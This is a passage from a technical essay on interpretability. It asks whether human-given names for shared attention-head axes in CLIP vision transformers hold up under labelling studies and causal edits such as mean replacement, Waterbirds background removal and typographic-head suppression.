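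Predicting what the model itself will do is harder. In *VisionLogic*, Geng, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had 465 participants study images with explanations and the model's answers, then predict its answers to new images. Explanations from ACE, an established method that groups similar image segments into concepts, hardly helped: accuracy was 1.01 times the baseline for telling huskies from wolves and 0.96 times for otters and beavers. Their own method, which checks explanations by blurring parts of the image, did significantly better than ACE on both tasks. Recognisable pictures alone may therefore not help people predict a model's behaviour.

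### Automatic labels and their scores

A subspace with 64 axes and several sets of random controls gives hundreds of directions to name, which makes automatic labelling attractive. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted a scoring method from language models to sparse autoencoders for images:

1. Find the ten images that most activate a feature, and divide each into a grid of 4 by 4 squares.
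2. Have a captioning model describe each square.
3. Give a language model the captions and activations for five of the images, and ask for the common concept.
4. Give a language model this concept and the captions for ten other images, the remaining five top images and five random ones. Ask it to predict the activation of each square.
5. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

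A control gives some reason to trust the method. When Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, the average score fell from 0.35 to −0.01, so the captions do provide information about where a feature is active. Across 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision model and dataset, the average scores ranged from 0.02 to 0.43. A low score is hard to interpret, however, because a caption may leave out the texture or shape that activates the feature.

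They also compared the automatic scores with those of 16 people. The correlation was 0.62, but it was based on 14 images and only two features, "branches" and "water", and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. The language model predicted the activations of both features better than the average participant. That result is useful for finding any description that predicts activations, but it doesn't show that people would recognise the same concept.

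The choice of test images makes the score too lenient for polysemantic axes. Suppose the 5,000 images in the earlier example come from a collection of 50,000, so that 6% of the collection shows fur. The five top images would all show text, and there would be a 73% chance that none of the five random images showed fur. Most tests would therefore include no image that could refute the name "text".

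Other automatic measures can't easily supply what is missing. Chiaburu and colleagues also computed a score for how similar a feature's strongly activating images are, along with measures of sparsity, reconstruction and the arrangement of the dictionary's directions. The similarity and prediction scores were not strongly correlated with each other or with any of the other measures, so a researcher who reports only one measure could reach a different conclusion by choosing another.

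### A protocol for shared axes

A study of shared axes in a vision transformer could combine these remedies as follows:

1. Compute the axes of the shared subspace. Add an equal number of randomly rotated axes from the same subspace and of random directions from the whole stream, and hide from everyone involved which is which.
2. For each direction, sample images from bands across the whole range, including the negative end. Mark the patches that score highest, and leave out class labels.
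3. Show half of the sample to one group of people, who write a name for each end or choose "no name".
4. Give only the names to a second group, and ask them to predict which of the remaining images score high. Include images from another collection.
5. Compare the accuracy for the three kinds of direction, separately for each band and collection.

The second group also needs images that fit the name but may not project strongly onto the axis. One feature in *DECODE* activates on words that begin with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which has its own feature. A list of the feature's top examples would not show this exception. For an axis named "striped", the test should include striped shirts, flags and fish, however strongly they project onto it.

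With 20 test images per direction, half of them high-scoring, someone who guesses will get at least 15 right about 2% of the time. If 15 were the pass mark, one or two of 64 axes would pass by luck. The accuracy for random directions is a better standard, and it will probably be above 50% because those directions contain real information too. When planning their study, Colin and colleagues found that testing more features improved the estimate for a whole model more than collecting more responses per feature. The same should hold for comparing three kinds of direction, but several people will need to test any particular axis before its name can be relied on.

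If the returned axes did better than the rotated ones, this would be good evidence that the decomposition had found nameable concepts. If the two did equally well, and both did better than random directions from the stream, the shared subspace would be unusually rich in nameable content, but the returned axes would match that content no better than the rotated ones. If all three did equally well, the names would not be evidence of anything particular to what the heads share.

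## Whether interventions confirm the name

People can use an axis's name to predict which images score high on it and still be wrong about what the network uses the axis for. Suppose an axis tracks stripes perfectly, but no later layer reads it, and the network recognises zebras by other means. Viewers could use the name "stripes" to predict the axis's score on any image, yet switching the axis off would not change the network's output. Anyone who wants to remove a property from a network therefore needs a causal test, which changes the axis and measures the effect on the output.

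### Removal, mean replacement and rescaling

Removing a unit direction v from a vector x means subtracting the projection of x onto v:

x − (v·x)v

The result has no component along v, and its components along all perpendicular directions stay the same. Mean replacement sets the component to its average over many images, m, instead of zero:

x − (v·x)v + mv

Rescaling multiplies the component by a number α:

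x + (α − 1)(v·x)v

Removal is the case α = 0. With α = −1 the component changes sign, which moves x twice as far as removal does.

Mean replacement is usually the safer choice. If the component lies between 8 and 12 for real images, removal sets it to 0, a value that later layers never received in training. Accuracy might then fall because the input is unusual, even if the network never used the component's differences between images. Setting the component to its mean of 10 removes those differences and changes little else.

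The effect of an intervention also depends on where one makes it. Removing v from the residual stream deletes what every head and MLP has written along it so far. Removing v from the output of head h is the same as replacing the head's value-output matrix W_VO,h with W_VO,h(I − vvᵀ), where I is the identity matrix. If v is one of the head's own writing singular vectors, this sets one singular value to zero. The other heads can still write along v, so to edit a shared axis, one would make the same replacement in every head of the group.

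### Birds on the wrong background

The Waterbirds dataset combines photographs of water birds and land birds with backgrounds of water or land. CLIP often misclassifies a bird whose background doesn't match, so researchers report accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background.

Gandelsman and colleagues used TextSpan's descriptions to hand-pick the heads that deal with geography or the location in an image, then replaced these heads' direct contributions with their averages. As a control, they did the same to ten random heads, five times, and reported the best result. Gentile and colleagues later edited single axes. They had GPT-5-mini rate the phrases for each of the 4,096 writing vectors in the last four layers from 1 to 5 for how strongly they related to backgrounds or locations. They then set the singular value to zero wherever the rating was 3 or more. As a control, they removed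 the same number of random singular vectors and averaged the results over five runs.

| Edit | Worst-group accuracy before | After | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole heads, mean replacement, ViT-B/16 | 45.6% | 57.5% | 52.3% |
| Whole heads, mean replacement, ViT-L/14 | 47.7% | 72.9% | 57.7% |
| Whole heads, mean replacement, ViT-H/14 | 37.2% | 43.3% | 37.0% |
| Whole heads, set to zero, ViT-L/14 | 47.9% | 68.0% | – |
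| Single axes, set to zero, ViT-L/14 | 47.9% | 70.6% | 45.1% |

The increase in worst-group accuracy from 48% to 73% is an early result and still the one people usually cite. The control makes it less striking. Replacing ten random heads raised accuracy by ten points in the best of five attempts, so accuracy can evidently rise a good deal even when the heads aren't chosen for their connection with backgrounds. The chosen heads still did 15 points better than the best random set. In the largest model, the gain was only six points.

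The axis edit has a cleaner control, and the researchers chose its axes from the weights and a list of phrases, without looking at any Waterbirds images. The edit is good evidence that the names are informative as a group. We can't infer much about any one name from it, because the axes were removed together and a wrongly named one could easily go unnoticed.

Gentile and colleagues' edit reached 70.6%, against 68.0% for removing whole heads, and they attribute the gain to the edit's finer detail. But an earlier experiment had already reached 72.9% with mean replacement of whole heads. That experiment also differed in changing only direct contributions. Even so, how a head is removed seems to matter at least as much as whether all of it is removed.

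An edit could also do well on this test without removing information about the background. CLIP chooses whichever of two class descriptions is closer to the image, so an edit that moved every image towards "water bird" would help it classify water birds on land, even if the information about land remained. A more direct check would be to test how well the edited model identifies backgrounds. If the names are right, it should be worse at this than before the edit, but still able to tell the birds apart on plain backgrounds.

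### Smaller effects from the same axes

Gentile and colleagues also tried to remove unsafe content, such as violence and nudity. They set the singular value to 0 for vectors whose phrases were strongly related to this content and to −1 for those whose phrases were moderately related. They then tested whether an unsafe query returned the matching safe item in the first ten results. The success rate rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. Safe-CLIP, a model that other researchers trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%.

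The reported improvement is so small that most of the influence of unsafe content must have survived the edit. The names could still be right, because an axis need not be the only place where the network stores a concept. The same content may also reach the output through MLPs, earlier layers or axes with other names.

A third edit rescaled the axes according to how closely their phrases matched the classes in a dataset, with no axis reduced below 80% of its strength. Accuracy rose by 1.0 point on flowers, 0.3 on aircraft and 0.8 on textures, while random rescaling lowered it by 0.1 to 0.3 points. These results give the phrases some support, but the differences are so small that I would want to see how much they vary between runs.

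### Weights learned from examples

Much larger gains are possible if the weights are learned from labelled images. ResiDual, Basile and colleagues' method, subtracts a head's average output, multiplies each principal component of that head's output by a learned weight, and converts the result back to the original coordinates. It therefore rescales axes, but each head has its own set. The axes come from ImageNet, and the weights are trained on each of ten other datasets.

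Applying ResiDual to the heads of OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 raised average accuracy from 70% to 91%. A linear map of the model's final output also reached 91%, but it needed about 590,000 learned parameters instead of 13,200. On photographs of house numbers, the original model reached 41%, the linear map 75%, and ResiDual 85%. The heads evidently contain information about digits that is hard to recover once their outputs have been added together.

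This shows that the axes are useful, but not that their names are correct, because the training doesn't use the names. It only increases whatever helps. Repeating the training on randomly rotated axes within each head would test whether the choice of axes matters. The paper's random control applies to whole heads instead. A model reduced to 5% of its heads averaged 33% when the heads were chosen at random and 71–73% when they were chosen by a score.

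One version comes close to using shared axes. It gives a single weight to each principal component of the final output, which is the sum of all head and MLP contributions, so every unit has the same axes. Its average accuracy was 84%, clearly worse than with separate axes for each head. But this version has only 768 weights, so the lower accuracy could be due to the common axes or just to having too few weights.

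### Heads that read text

If someone sticks a label with the word "Goose" on a picture of a cat, CLIP may classify the picture as a goose. Two recent papers from one research group locate the heads responsible and suppress them. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* does this without training anything:

1. Add text to ordinary images, so that the positions of the patches with text are known.
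2. For each head, draw random directions in its internal space, 16 for every dimension.
3. For each direction, compute how much its activation would grow if the class token paid more attention to each patch, and compare patches with and without text.
4. Average over the directions, and select heads that score more than one standard deviation above the mean of their layer.
5. In the selected heads, make the class token attend only to itself, so that nothing reaches it from the patches.

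The edit changes the attention patterns of whole heads, not what they write to the residual stream. Random directions are good enough to find these heads. If the score doesn't depend on finding a "text" axis, sensitivity to text probably extends over much of the head's subspace, which fits better with naming subspaces than axes.

On photographs of objects with misleading labels, ViT-L/14's accuracy rose from 54.6% to 68.9%, and the share of images for which it gave the written word as its answer fell from 39.0% to 21.2%. This is a better test of the name than Waterbirds because the second figure measures the named property itself. In a larger model, ViT-H/14, suppressing four heads raised accuracy from 53.4% to 66.5%, suppressing 15 raised it to 76.3%, and suppressing 24 brought no further gain. Several heads therefore contribute to reading text, which makes text a good candidate for a shared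 axis, but the result doesn't show whether those heads write along a common direction.

The second paper, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), trains a separate dictionary for each head to score it. Suppressing heads raised average accuracy on the same test from 55.1% to 70.8% across five sizes of CLIP, and lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs from 81.5% to 81.1%. The largest loss for any one model was 2.9 points. Suppressing a head only on images where its output was unusually large reduced that loss to 0.4 points.

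Liu and colleagues argue that the single head is the right unit, partly because the outputs of late heads are nearly uncorrelated. However, their measure compares which images produce similar outputs in each head, not where in the stream the heads write. Two heads could write along the same axis in response to different things and still be uncorrelated by this measure.

Both papers mainly compare their methods with other defences against misleading text, not with suppressing random heads. Ordinary photographs are a weak check for side effects, since recognising a dog, for example, rarely depends on reading. If the name "text" is right, the edited model should do worse at tasks that require reading, such as identifying a shop from its sign.

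### Colour words in captions

*Head Pursuit* has the most careful controls, although its experiments concern language models, including the text-generating part of the vision-language model LLaVA. It selects the heads whose outputs are best explained by a list of words, such as colour names, and then reverses the sign of their entire output. For comparison, it does the same to ten random sets of heads, with equal numbers from each layer.

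Reversing 16 heads, out of roughly a thousand, almost eliminated colour words from LLaVA's captions. For example, one caption no longer described a dachshund's sweater as pink. The captions kept more than 80% of their original score for agreement with captions written by people. Multiplying the output of 32 selected heads by five increased the number of target words by over 60%. The results for words about sentiment and quantity were similar.

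An effect in both directions, with most other content intact, is much better evidence than a single change in accuracy. But the method picks heads by the words they promote, and these heads come after the vision encoder. They may control whether LLaVA's output *mentions* a colour, rather than whether the model can identify the colour in the image. Asking the edited model "Is the sweater pink?" would help to distinguish these possibilities.

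The side effects of an intervention can also point to a better name. Heads chosen for handwritten digits and house numbers mattered for recognising traffic signs, many of which contain numbers, so "numbers" describes these heads better than "handwriting" or "houses". In a text-only model, reversing eight heads chosen for country names harmed performance on questions about countries more than on other questions. Reversing heads chosen by a simpler method harmed both equally, but those heads would have looked just as specific to countries if only the country questions had been tested.

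### Shared directions in language models

None of these edits acts on a subspace fitted to many heads of a vision model. The two relevant cases are in language models. Wang deleted a two-dimensional shared subspace but did not name its axes. *Talking Heads* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2024) used singular value decompositions to trace how heads in different layers of GPT-2 communicate, and found a three-dimensional subspace that represents an item's position in a list. Moving the activations within this subspace changed which item the model picked out, and edits based on this mechanism often improved recall from lists by more than 20%. Moving activations gives stronger evidence for a name than deleting the subspace does, because the effect of each new value has to match what the name implies.

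### When removal hits the wrong concept

An edit can seem to confirm a name even when the axis mixes two concepts. In the earlier example, a zebra has coordinates (1, 0) for "striped" and "red", and a tomato has (0, 1). Suppose the decomposition returns the axis halfway between the two, and a viewer names it "striped". Removing this axis turns the zebra into (0.5, −0.5), which halves its stripe score, as expected if the name were right. But the tomato becomes (−0.5, 0.5), so its red score also halves. A test that measured only stripes would not detect this.

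Some damage to other concepts is unavoidable. If the directions for red and orange are 30 degrees apart, removing "red" lowers the orange score of an orange patch from 1 to 1 − cos² 30°, or 0.25. Researchers could calculate this expected damage from the angle between the directions and treat only damage beyond it as evidence against the axis's name. They need to check many more concepts for an axis shared by 64 heads than for one used by a single head, because each head may combine the axis with different information.

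The random control also has to be equally strong. A late head's first principal component has about six times as much variance as a random direction in the same head, on average. Removing the random direction is therefore a much smaller edit, and would probably do less harm even if neither direction had any meaning. To change the output by the same typical amount, the shift along the random direction would have to be about 2.5 times as large as the one mean replacement makes. Removing equal numbers of singular vectors, as Gentile and colleagues did, controls for this only if the two sets have similar singular values and similar inputs.

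### Dormant pathways

A subtler problem affects even an edit that changes only the named behaviour. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes it in language models. The paper examines patching, in which researchers copy the component along a direction from one input to another and check whether the output changes to match.

Copying a component along an axis from one image to another can change the output even if the network doesn't use that axis to recognise the concept. For example, a network could have two perpendicular directions, d and n. The component along d is 1 for striped images and 0 for plain ones, but nothing later in the network uses it. The component along n is 0 for all real images, but would push the output towards "striped" if it were active. Neither direction explains how the network recognises stripes. A striped image has a component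 of 0.71 along the axis v = (d + n)/√2, and a plain one has 0. Copying the 0.71 into the plain image gives it a component of 0.5 along both d and n. The copied value came entirely from d, which the network ignores, but it moves the output towards "striped" by activating n, which is normally dormant.

The same thing can happen with removal. Removing v from the striped image changes it from (1, 0) to (0.5, −0.5) and pushes the output away from "striped", while plain images do not change. We would expect the same result from a correctly named axis.

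Makelov and colleagues report such cases in real language models and warn that methods that search for the direction with the largest effect may find them. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagree in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that the definition of an illusion also covers intuitive and desirable explanations, and argue that the examples found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

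The reply gives a good reason not to reject an axis just because it has a disconnected part. The risk seems lower for axes computed from weights, since nobody selected them for their effect on a behaviour. But a head's weights determine only where it writes, not whether any later component reads the output, so the problem could still arise.

In the last layers of CLIP, it is fairly easy to check whether the part of an axis that carries information about a concept can directly affect the output. The final map into the joint image-text space deletes a quarter of the stream's dimensions, so part of almost any axis has no direct effect on the output. One can split an axis into the part the map keeps and the part it deletes, then repeat the edit with only the part it keeps. If the effect on the named concept disappears, the information about the concept was in the deleted part. This test covers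 only direct contributions to the output. For earlier layers, one would have to repeat it for the parts of the stream that later heads and MLPs use.

### A test for a shared axis

Suppose researchers have fitted a shared subspace to the 64 late heads of a CLIP model, and people have named one of its axes "striped". Before editing anything, the researchers should write down what they expect to happen if the name is right. Replacing the component along this axis with its mean in all 64 heads should make the model worse at distinguishing striped shirts from plain ones, and striped fish from plain fish. Its ability to recognise colours, shapes and objects should fall by no more than the angles between their directions and the axis imply. Increasing the component for an image of a plain shirt should move the image vector towards the text vector for "striped", and smaller changes should have smaller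 effects. These results are less likely to occur by accident than a rise in accuracy on one dataset.

The researchers should repeat everything with randomly rotated axes from the same subspace, scaled to change the heads' outputs by the same amount. Removing any axis from a subspace rich in visual information will probably harm stripe recognition a little. Removing the returned axis should harm it more than removing almost any rotated axis does, and should harm recognition of other concepts less.

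Finally, researchers should make the edit in one head at a time. Editing all heads together might have little effect even if several of them use the axis, because their contributions can cancel. One head could also produce nearly the whole effect. In that case "striped" might be a good name for what that head writes along the axis, but it wouldn't describe anything the heads share.
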